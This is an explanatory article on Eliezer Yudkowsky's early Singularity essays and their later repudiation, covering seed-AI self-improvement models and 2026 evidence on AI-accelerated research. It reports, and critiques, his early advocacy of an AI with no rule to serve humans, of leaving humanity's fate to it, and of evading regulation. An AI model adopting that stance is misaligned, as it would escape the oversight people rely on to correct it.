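# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early website and his disavowal of its Singularity writings

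## What was on Yudkowsky's early website?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence, known today for warning that machines much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. He first held nearly the opposite view, and between 1996 and 2001 he kept a personal website with essays urging readers to help build a self-improving AI as fast as they could. He later marked those essays obsolete. In 2008, in a series of blog posts now known as Coming of Age, he explained why he had come to think the essays' central moral argument was wrong and dangerous.

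Yudkowsky was seventeen when the first two essays went up, and self-taught, with no high school or college education. The essays' central idea came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create minds smarter than human ones, whether through AI, large computer networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still smarter minds. He called this point the Singularity, beyond which the models people use to think about the future would be useless. He credited the idea of a runaway process to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge listed human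 extinction among the possible outcomes, and he doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined or hold it to built-in rules.

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, as he described two years later in a mailing-list message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998). On page 47 of the book, he read a sentence about a place "where extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Within months he published *Staring into the Singularity* and, he added in the message, "got large chunks of it wrong." He was therefore correcting himself in public long before his better-known disavowals.

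This message went to the Extropians' list. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. It lists Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was less admiring in *The Extropian Creed* (2000), where he called their utopia "sketchy but fabulous" and saw Social Darwinism in it.

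Yudkowsky announced his new pages on the Extropians list, where members argued over them. By May 1997, in the thread *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), one member was citing Yudkowsky's "Algernon's Law" against the hope of smart drugs without side effects, while another thought the idea too new to be called a law and preferred "hypothesis". The list's archive is now the best way to date the site, but the earliest messages are missing. In June 1999 a long-standing member told Yudkowsky that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived its early days. In *Re: Nextropians* (1999), Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of a great library.

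### The addresses

In September 1998 Yudkowsky signed his messages with links to two essays at pobox.com/~sentience. Their location when he first announced them in 1996 is less certain. The pobox address was a forwarding address, which let him move the files without breaking links. On the page for a new mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he asked readers to bookmark the pobox version.

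In June 1999 Emlyn O'Regan, who had ended up at singularity.posthuman.com, asked whether there was a more correct address. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that the "correct" one was at pobox.com and forwarded to the one O'Regan had found. The posthuman.com domain probably belonged to Brian Atkins, who co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky a year later. Molloy (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, quoted a message that Atkins had sent from an e-mail address at that domain.

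The next domain was sysopmind.com. Its earliest dated appearance is a link in Yudkowsky's *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* (2000), sent on 11 October. If the files went straight from one host to the other, they moved between June 1999 and that day. The date is hard to narrow further because Yudkowsky was still giving out the pobox forwarding address in January 2000, and anyone who used it wouldn't have noticed the move.

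The site's upper-level page was called "The Low Beyond", a name apparently taken from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which the Beyond is a region of the galaxy where minds can grow past human limits. A surviving copy of Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996) has a link reading "Up to The Low Beyond" and a last-updated date of 26 February 1999. This is only weak evidence that the name was in use by early 1999, because Yudkowsky could have changed the navigation links on every page later without updating the dates.

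It is unclear when yudkowsky.net took over. *Staring into the Singularity* was still on one of Yudkowsky's sites in October 2005, when Papworth (2005) quoted its opening lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* and referred readers to the site for the rest. The site map of his current site does not list *Staring into the Singularity* or any of the other essays described below. The closest piece on that domain is *Singularity Fun Theory*, from January 2002, which now also has a notice saying it is obsolete.

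### The documents

Yudkowsky gave the sizes of two of these as 210 and 403 kilobytes. At six characters per word, that is about 35,000 and 67,000 words, less whatever the HTML tags took up.

- *Staring into the Singularity* went up on 18 November 1996. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), Yudkowsky described it as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human being would be. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. The last known version is *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), dated 27 May 2001.

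- *Algernon's Law*, announced the same day, took him a week to write. It is a guide to raising human intelligence by surgery, and its title comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The law holds that any simple, large improvement to human intelligence must come with an evolutionary cost, since otherwise evolution would have found it already. Yudkowsky thought some of those costs worth paying. He proposed stimulating an emotion in the brain so that a linked ability would draw neurons away from others, and testing this on chimpanzees before trying it on children.

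- *Coding a Transhuman AI* is a design for a seed AI, one that starts below human level but can redesign itself and so grow more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, announced it on 7 September 1998 as about half finished at 210K. It grew out of an answer to Max More, a leading Extropian, who doubted that human-level AI would jump straight to something superhuman. The word "temp" was optimistic. He expected the full version to take perhaps another two weeks, yet the file O'Regan was reading nine months later still had "temp" in its name. A rewritten version 2.0a, 180K long, came out on 18 May 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, presented it with the sentence "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

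- *Singularity Analysis*, also from 1998, is a set of what he called educated guesses about life after the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, was replying to the Singularity Colloquium, a round of comments on Vinge's idea in which his own contribution had a limit of 1,500 words. He takes up More's doubt at length, then goes through reasons why superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human) might leave people alone, giving each a rough likelihood.

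- A set of questions and answers on the meaning of life was online by 2 June 1999, when he put its address in his signature. Its first date is uncertain.

- *The Singularitarian Principles*, version 1.0, has the date 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology, and who works to that end. Four principles belong to the definition. One of them, "Globalism", requires a Singularitarian to share whatever fate the Singularity brings to the rest of humanity. The remaining principles describe what such people tend to believe, and he disclaimed any special authority over them.

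- *The Plan to Singularity* came out on the same New Year's Day and was nearly twice as long as the first *Coding*. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, gave its size as 403K and its target date as 2010. It sets out how open-source programmers might start an AI industry that would lead to a seed AI, with estimates of what it would cost to begin.

### Versions and surviving copies

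Yudkowsky maintained these pages like software. Each had a version number, and when he changed his mind or found a mistake, he edited the existing file and raised the number. *The Plan to Singularity* came in two formats, one long file for reading through and a set of short ones for browsing, which he generated with a script he had written.

In a notice at the top of *Singularity Analysis*, he also let anyone mirror the page if they left nothing out, marked their changes and linked to the original. A mirror keeps the page as it was when someone copied it, so two accurate copies of an essay can differ, and both may carry the date of the first version.

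This has confused readers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* wondered how an essay from 1996 could mention the Singularity Institute, which was founded in 2000. Another replied that the earliest copy they could find of *Staring into the Singularity* had been updated in 2000 to add links to the new organisation. *Algernon's Law* has the same problem. Its header gives a creation date of 18 November 1996, but the text refers to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which did not exist until 1998. The wording of the law also differs slightly. In the 1996 announcement it covers "any simple enhancement of the human mind", but in the surviving copy it covers only a "simple major enhancement". Yudkowsky may have tightened the law later, or he may just have been paraphrasing it in the announcement.

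The *Principles* are a more serious case, because the surviving copy is version 1.0.2, revised on 19 April 2001. In October 2000, while recommending them to another list member, he had looked through them and remarked that they needed revision. The surviving copy has passages on Friendly AI, his term for an AI deliberately designed to have goals that are good for humanity, and he says there that its invention has made things "a bit more complicated". According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had released the first draft of the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* the day before that revision. Those passages should therefore not be taken as his opinion on New Year's Day 2000.

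The mirrored copy of the *Plan* is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001, and the last known copy of *Staring* is from 27 May. All three copies therefore come from the six weeks after the *Creating Friendly AI* draft, when he was rethinking questions he had answered confidently in the essays. Some of the edits may have been trivial, but the mailing-list messages are still safer evidence of what he believed in 1998, because he could not revise them later.

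Readers now rely on copies hosted by other people. *Singularity Analysis*, the *Principles* and the *Plan* are on a mirror at textfiles.meulie.net, and *Algernon's Law* is on gwern.net, the site of the writer Gwern Branwen. Version 1.2.5 of *Staring* is on the Internet Archive, which stores old snapshots of web pages. Quotations in *Singularity Analysis* and in O'Regan's questions about it preserve parts of the 1998 *Coding*, and the announcement includes its table of contents.

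### The Singularity Institute

In September 1999 Yudkowsky asked the Extropians list who had founded groups such as the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, where their first money came from, and what their charters said. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) told readers they could guess why he wanted to know but shouldn't take it as a promise. Four months later the *Plan* had a section proposing a nonprofit "Singularity Institute", which would begin with one or two full-time developers and seek money from foundations and, later, Silicon Valley millionaires.

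He founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines, its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The organisation took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

The founding made much of *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) out of date within eight months of publication. On 1 September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete and explained why in a note at the top. A private research team would design the seed AI, the institute did not plan at that point to use open-source development, and there might be no need to start an AI industry first. He attributed the change mainly to the second version of *Coding*, which had persuaded him that the job might take fewer resources than he had thought. If it proved harder after all, the old plan could serve as a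 fallback. His strategy had changed, but his goal was still to reach the Singularity quickly.

The institute had its own website at singinst.org by 14 September 2000, and Yudkowsky's AI work and early introductory material moved there. The site also came to host one of his personal projects, the Singularitarian mailing list he had started in 1999, with a notice that the list should count as his own. In October 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* that the institute had taken its "An Introduction to the Singularity" offline as outdated. Two new pages replaced it, one on what the Singularity is and one on why anyone should work toward it.

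## How did the early essays expect superintelligence to arise?

*Staring into the Singularity* opens by supposing that computing speed doubles every two years, and asks what will change once AIs take over the research. Yudkowsky still opened the 2001 version with this question. Papworth's quotation preserves the lines that follow it.

His answer was that the research would speed up along with the computers. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. Two years after AIs match human beings, their speed doubles. They now get through two years of work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total is finite:

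2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs would be about a thousand times faster than at the start, and about 34 hours of the four years would be left. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, would all have to fit into those hours. Yudkowsky had posted the argument to the Extropians list in three lines two days before the essay went up, adding that the mathematical name for such a thing was a singularity. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a version of the idea in 1985.

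In the essay he gave 2021 as the year when computers would match the brain's raw processing power. His working is clearer in an e-mail, *Nanotechnology*, which Yudkowsky (1996) sent ten days after the announcement to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. He put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12, a gap of 100,000 times, or nearly 17 doublings. At 18 months each, those take 25 years, which gives 2021. With an 18-month doubling time, the shrinking series adds up to three years instead of four, hence his date of about 2025 for the Singularity. The essay's 2021 probably rests on 18 months too, since the two-year doubling time in its opening question would have put the match at around 2030.

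Yudkowsky told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years, and a few lines later called the arguments for this "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because bacteria that keep doubling in a dish don't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. So he didn't take the series of doublings as a literal forecast, but thought real minds might advance faster than it implied.

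The series depends above all on the assumption that research speeds up in exact proportion to how fast the researchers think. But making better chips also requires factories and tests, which don't speed up when the designers think faster. Suppose this work takes six months of the first two-year doubling and six months of every later one. The doubling times are then 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, never falling below six months. Progress still approaches four times its original speed, but computing power never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky's argument also required that there be no physical limit on speed, and that AI software as good as a human mind be ready when the hardware was.

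The economist Robin Hanson found another weak point in the same week of November 1996. He wrote on the list that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step, and that nobody knew enough to rule this out. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. (Moore's Law is the observation that chips double in power every couple of years.) The reply fails because Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same two years of thought, which is what Hanson was questioning. If each doubling needed twice the work of the last, researchers who doubled in speed each time would still take two years over every doubling.

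Yudkowsky later became more careful about what limits research. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he asked how Moore's Law would change if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers. He expected little change, perhaps nineteen months per doubling with slower computers or seventeen with faster ones, instead of eighteen, because as far as he knew computing power wasn't what limited their work. The engineers think at human speed whatever computer they use, so the example doesn't refute the 1996 argument, but it shows he accepted that research has several inputs and that a large increase in one of them may achieve little.

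### A program that rewrites itself

By 1998 Yudkowsky was more interested in better software than in faster chips. The seed AI of *Coding a Transhuman AI* would improve by rewriting its own program, and he wanted to build it from specialised modules, much as the brain has areas devoted to sight. The key module was a "codic cortex", which would let the AI perceive code directly, both while writing it and while it ran, and find mistakes easily. The visual cortex lets people see a shape without working it out point by point, but they have nothing similar for code. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a blind painter.

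The AI would also combine conscious thought with a computer's speed at routine work, which Yudkowsky called "The AI Advantage". He illustrated this with Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten him in 1997. A mind that combined the two could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, black out for a fraction of a second while it checked a million moves, and come back with the answer.

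Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, the closest thing to a seed AI that already existed. Eurisko used rules of thumb that it could revise, and it had come up with things no human had in fields from game-playing to chip design. But it could not program itself for new fields. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a seed AI was likely to get stuck at the stage where it could tune its existing parts but did not yet understand its own design well enough to add new ones.

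In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky rejected the view that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, and expected a mind to need a lot of brilliant, original design. The AI systems of 2026 came about differently. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how a language model first learns to predict text and is then trained by reinforcement learning to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Nobody built a codic cortex for these models by hand. Yudkowsky's claim that source code was the natural domain of AI has held up better, since programming was one of the first professions in which AI became really useful.

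*Singularity Analysis* comes closest to a theory of how such a program would grow. In it, Yudkowsky related an AI's power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of a given amount of power. Together they determine the AI's intelligence, and a more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which raises efficiency again. Power stays roughly constant in the short term, so growth at first depends on how much each gain in intelligence raises efficiency.

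Simple numbers, which are not his, show the two cases. Let the AI's first improvement be worth 1 unit of intelligence.

- If each gain brings a further gain half as large, the AI gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2. It has hit what he called a bottleneck.
- If each gain brings one 1.1 times as large, the total is about 16 after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty. The AI has passed what he called the Transcend Point.

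In his model the ratio can change. An AI might stay at 0.5 for a long time, then understand its own architecture and jump to 1.1. It might also get past a bottleneck by running ten times slower to search ten times more widely. He placed a "Singularity Point" further up, where the AI is intelligent enough to improve hardware as well, so that power rises along with efficiency. He wrote that what happened after that depended on whom you asked: the process might go on forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

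This is a better argument than the one from 1996 because rewriting code doesn't have to wait for a chip factory, and the model now includes Hanson's worry as the possibility that the ratio stays below one. But Yudkowsky had no measurements of that ratio, and he called the description qualitative. He returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", much the same ratio as before.

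### Max More's objection

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, but he questioned whether it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this the best objection raised in the colloquium, and his answer changes direction several times.

Yudkowsky began by denying that a human-level AI would be at human level. He argued that a program with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and the codic cortex, so it would be a far better programmer than the people who wrote it. If it got stuck, it would do so earlier, while trying to understand its own architecture. He thought this was probably the last bottleneck, but called that "just a guess".

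Yudkowsky then argued for More's view himself. All human beings have roughly the same level of intelligence, he wrote, which may be a coincidence or may mark a barrier that stops every kind of mind in the same place. His own Algernon's Law also supported this view, since it implies that evolution had already made all the easy improvements. He admitted that, stated this way, More's view "begins to sound almost inevitable".

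Yudkowsky answered the argument from human uniformity by saying that the brain doesn't redesign itself. Genes lay down its architecture, and a low-level process wires up the neurons without any help from the person's intelligence. Humans have never been in the self-improvement loop he was describing, so where their intelligence stopped is no guide to where an AI's would stop. This is a good reply, but his claim that human intelligence was easy to enhance by giving more neurons to an ability was much weaker. By his own account, it rested on evidence he had personally witnessed and could not formally prove without more experiments.

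Yudkowsky's largest concession was about hardware, because nobody knew how much computing power a seed AI would need. If it took a hundred times the power of a brain just to get a crude one running, then an AI that reached the Transcend Point would have a huge surplus and would improve rapidly. If human programmers were more efficient than evolution, the first human-level AI might run on a tenth of a brain's power, with no surplus. It could then stay at human level for years, while the available hardware doubled two or three times. He thought this could last ten years at most, but did not derive the figure. His best estimate was still a bottleneck somewhere below human level, followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would quickly take the AI past human level. By the end, the two men disagreed about how long the pause would last and where it would come, and Yudkowsky had said more than once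 that More could be right.

### The plan and the race

*The Plan to Singularity* explains Yudkowsky's haste. He thought AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity, and that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He therefore described the project as a race to build a seed AI before a war fought with nanotechnology could destroy humanity, and ideally before such a war had killed a large part of it. The AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next, and at the time he was willing to leave that decision to it. He set the target at 2010 and preferred 2005. He meant these dates as deadlines, not forecasts, and said that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

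A mind seemed to him too complex for any one team with a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work:

- Volunteers would develop the core architecture, Aicore, as open-source software, on the model of the operating system Linux. A good new idea would then attract programmers, where in a closed project it would only use up money.
- They would also develop Flare, a new programming language, as an early step towards a compiler that could optimise itself.
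- Companies would build an industry on top of Aicore. Instead of trying to replace human experts, they would sell AI as a tool for cheaper and more reliable software. Information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would pay for a lot of development.
- A nonprofit would pay for the first prototype and the final seed AI, which would run on rented supercomputers.

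Yudkowsky had once planned to run the final program across the internet, but he dropped the idea mainly because it would have been an easy target for protest and regulation. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any rules that passed, moving the open-source project to Australia or China if necessary. He doubted that the safest route was available, because it depended on almost nobody hearing of the Singularity and believing in it, apart from a minority who loved technology.

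Neither deadline was met. Flare was cancelled in 2003, and the AI industry eventually developed without any contribution from Aicore. More importantly, there was no nanotechnological war by 2010 and there has been none since, so the danger that was supposed to justify the hurry was not there. The dates from 1996 have also passed, including the end of the thirty years Yudkowsky gave human history, which came in November 2026.

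### AI doing AI research in 2026

The opening question of *Staring into the Singularity* is no longer hypothetical, because AI now does a good deal of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because its model Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic added that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has discussed why productivity can rise less than the amount of code. If the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling, which the 1996 series leaves out. If coding was half the work, for example, output can at most double.

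The most direct attempt to measure the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Their estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative,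 including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding.

A rival explanation is that reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, caused the speedup. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on the METR report, pointed out that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that, and Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures and also traced it to reasoning models. It is hard to choose between the two explanations from the public numbers alone.

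Another METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), examines pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. It uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Research didn't necessarily speed up sevenfold. A LessWrong user suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the decline in loss should slow again. Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on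 a scale of general capability.

Yudkowsky was right that AIs would come to do AI research, and the pace has probably risen partly because of it. None of this evidence concerns the mechanism he started from, AIs designing ever-faster chips. One doubling of pace also can't settle whether the process will run away, because ratios of 0.5 and 1.1 can't be told apart until there has been at least a second gain. Hardware complicates the comparison too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements to AI software help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so part of what looks like better software depends on having more computers. He guesses that the effect is small, and asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would show whether he is right.

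## Why did he first trust a superintelligence to be moral, and what changed his mind?

Yudkowsky was willing to let a superintelligence decide humanity's fate because he thought it would know right from wrong better than people did and would act on that knowledge. He worked out parts of his argument for this in enough detail to put them into a program.

### The argument from objective value

Yudkowsky gave an early version of his reasoning on 3 December 1996, two weeks after *Staring into the Singularity* went up, in an Extropians list thread about "Singularity-worship". He replied that he based his claim that "The Powers will be ethical" on 20K of thinking about how minds handle goals.

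Yudkowsky wrote that most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A mind that questions its goals will skip the walk if a tissue is already at hand. If it keeps questioning, it reaches goals that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. He defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself, compared it to a First Cause, and concluded that it would be the same for every mind. He expected a superintelligence to look for this goal because it would question all its goals automatically. He admitted that the superintelligence's ethics depended on whether a self-justifying goal could override built-in ones, so he opposed giving AIs fixed "Laws of Robotics".

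The full argument goes like this:

1. Either some outcomes are objectively better than others, or none are.
2. If some are, people have failed to work out which. A superintelligence could find out, and would then act on the answer.
3. If none are, nothing anyone does is better or worse than anything else, so building a superintelligence can't be a mistake.
4. People should therefore build one, however likely or unlikely objective value is.

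A table shows why the likelihood drops out. The 10 and the 4 are arbitrary numbers, while the zeros come from the third step.

| | Build a superintelligence | Don't build one |
|---|---|---|
| Objective value exists (probability p) | 10 | 4 |
| No objective value (probability 1 − p) | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of building is 10p and that of not building is 4p, so building has the higher expected value whenever p is above zero. If p is 0.9, the values are 9 and 3.6. If p is 0.01, they are 0.1 and 0.04. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless, but said he didn't worry about the possibility because it cancelled out. He expected a superintelligence that discovered life was meaningless to lose all its goals and go quiet.

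The table shows only that the bottom row can't affect the choice. For the 10 to outweigh the 4, a superintelligence still has to find objective value and follow it. Yudkowsky expected this because he thought moral questions were questions of truth, and that truths survive repeated self-redesign better than falsehoods. He reasoned that an arbitrary goal would drop out at some stage and, with nothing to support it, would not come back. He gave an 85% chance that rational goals were certain to win above some level of intelligence, at least in AIs that people could design.

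### The interim goal system

*Coding a Transhuman AI* turned this reasoning into a design, and Yudkowsky explained the steps when the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned it in February 1999. The AI starts with no goals and considers two possibilities: either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero. If every goal has a value of zero, all choices are equally good, so the AI can ignore that possibility and act as if the other were true, without having to believe it. This gives the AI a goal, G, whose content it doesn't know. But it knows some general things about goals, such as that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, so thinking about G becomes worth doing. The AI derives other provisional goals in the same way and acts on them until it is intelligent enough to find out what G is.

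The design came with a "Prime Directive" against putting arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the AI. The writer Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Yudkowsky answered that programmers should try anyway. He said they should avoid coercion and lies, check the goal reasoning three times, make sure the AI knew it could be wrong, and otherwise let it make up its own mind. When another member suggested programming in rational self-interest, Yudkowsky rejected the idea. He wanted the AI to have no basic rules at all, "Not to serve the humans, not to serve yourself", and not even a rule to serve the truth.

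Bostrom raised an objection that was harder to answer. He argued that if there was an objective morality, a superintelligence with a free intellect should discover it and correct its starting values. Yudkowsky should therefore not mind starting it off with respect for human rights, since this would do no harm if he was right and might save everyone if he was wrong. Yudkowsky said he would be happy for the debate to end with this outcome, but he still preferred interim goals. He feared that an AI with a fixed goal might also derive its own version of that goal and go insane over the conflict.

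Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), he imagined two AIs that differed only in their goals. Bostrom's had a fixed goal of maximising joy, and Yudkowsky's had an interim goal system. Both had precautions, such as not harming humans. He thought they would behave alike until they redesigned their own goal systems. His AI could then rebuild its goals from the reasoning behind them, while Bostrom's might mistake its fixed goal for a leftover from bad programming and discard it.

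This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI's goals to survive self-modification. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he had realised that same day that an AI might not need a goal system at all. He admitted that such a redesign would have taken him completely by surprise a week earlier, though he still thought his old design would have survived it.

The link with objective morality was weakening too. That February Yudkowsky granted that an AI might believe in objective or subjective morality, depending on its design. In March he announced that he had "decoupled" the two ideas. The AI only had to assume that one option was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. But if an option is most correct only to the AI, there is no longer any reason to expect it to be good for anyone else.

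### "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams"

In this message of 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky explained what he thought he had got wrong in his first essay. He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had assumed that he would therefore survive and become one. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", because simple efficiency might require it. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. He reasoned that all earlier generations had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. Some generation would have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, and he saw no reason to put it off.

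He had already written in 1996 that he wouldn't care, ethically speaking, if superintelligences ground people up for atoms, as long as human lives had no objective meaning. By 1998 he accepted that people might die even if the superintelligence was ethical and everything went as planned.

He added that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by probabilities between 0% and 90%. He considered this an advantage because he could weigh arguments calmly when none of them threatened his plans. It also meant that almost no evidence of danger could have changed what he did.

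*Singularity Analysis* reduces humanity's fate to three questions: whether superintelligences need atoms for anything, whether they consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they need atoms and don't value humans, Yudkowsky wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and concluded that he didn't know the answers and didn't need to know them. He used gentler language in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), written for a general audience, which describes humanity's role as "to become or create our successors".

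Late in 1998 a list member, Billy Brown, called the attempt to create a sentient, self-enhancing AI "*extremely* dangerous". Both he and Yudkowsky thought people could not impose lasting constraints on such a system. Brown therefore wanted to build a non-sentient tool instead, which he thought could solve many of the same problems and perhaps speed up human enhancement. Yudkowsky replied that someone would build a seed AI eventually, so what mattered was who built it and when. He also doubted that a program would be much use if it couldn't examine itself or set its own subgoals. He ended by saying that he would trust an AI over any human being, including himself.

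### Where the argument fails

The zeros in the bottom row are correct only on a scale of objective value, because people in that case still want to live. Suppose that being killed by a superintelligence is worth −100 to them and carrying on as before is worth 0. The expected value of building is then 10p − 100(1 − p), against 4p for not building. The probability p no longer cancels out, and building is better only if p is above about 94%.

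A defender could reply that without objective value there is no reason to respect anyone's preferences. But there would be no reason to disregard them either, and people would still have them. It is also debatable whether preferences and objective value belong on the same scale, but assigning zero to the case without objective value doesn't avoid that problem.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that any two equal numbers in the bottom row would have cancelled, whether both were 0 or both were 100, because only differences between outcomes matter in such a calculation. He had been thinking of value as a kind of stuff that life either contained or lacked.

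He found a worse mistake in the top row. He had thought of "should" as compelling any mind that works it out, and had assumed without noticing that people mean this by "right". But a mind can know a moral truth without being moved by it. An AI that wants only to make paperclips might learn that killing is objectively wrong, use this to predict when people will try to stop it, and go on making paperclips.

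This point generalizes to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but refers to "final goals" instead of ethics to avoid treating AIs as if they were human. One exception is a mind that badly wanted to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with objective morality, and it is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. It still defeats Yudkowsky's early argument, which required every sufficiently intelligent mind to follow the good.

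One could object that nobody can write a complicated final goal into a machine by hand, so the machine would have to learn its goals, and that learning might involve moral reasoning. This gives some hope for particular designs, but the design would still have to make the machine care about the right lessons.

Yudkowsky later thought he had generalised from people to AI. In a December 2004 mailing-list message, he recalled adults repeatedly telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He considered this false of humans, and believed that arguing against it had made him prone to the opposite mistake about AI.

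### What he remembered in 2008

*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* collects twelve posts that he wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, most of them in September 2008. He wrote them from memory, and warned that he couldn't stand rereading his old writing and wasn't sure of the order of events, so the messages from the time serve as a check on his account.

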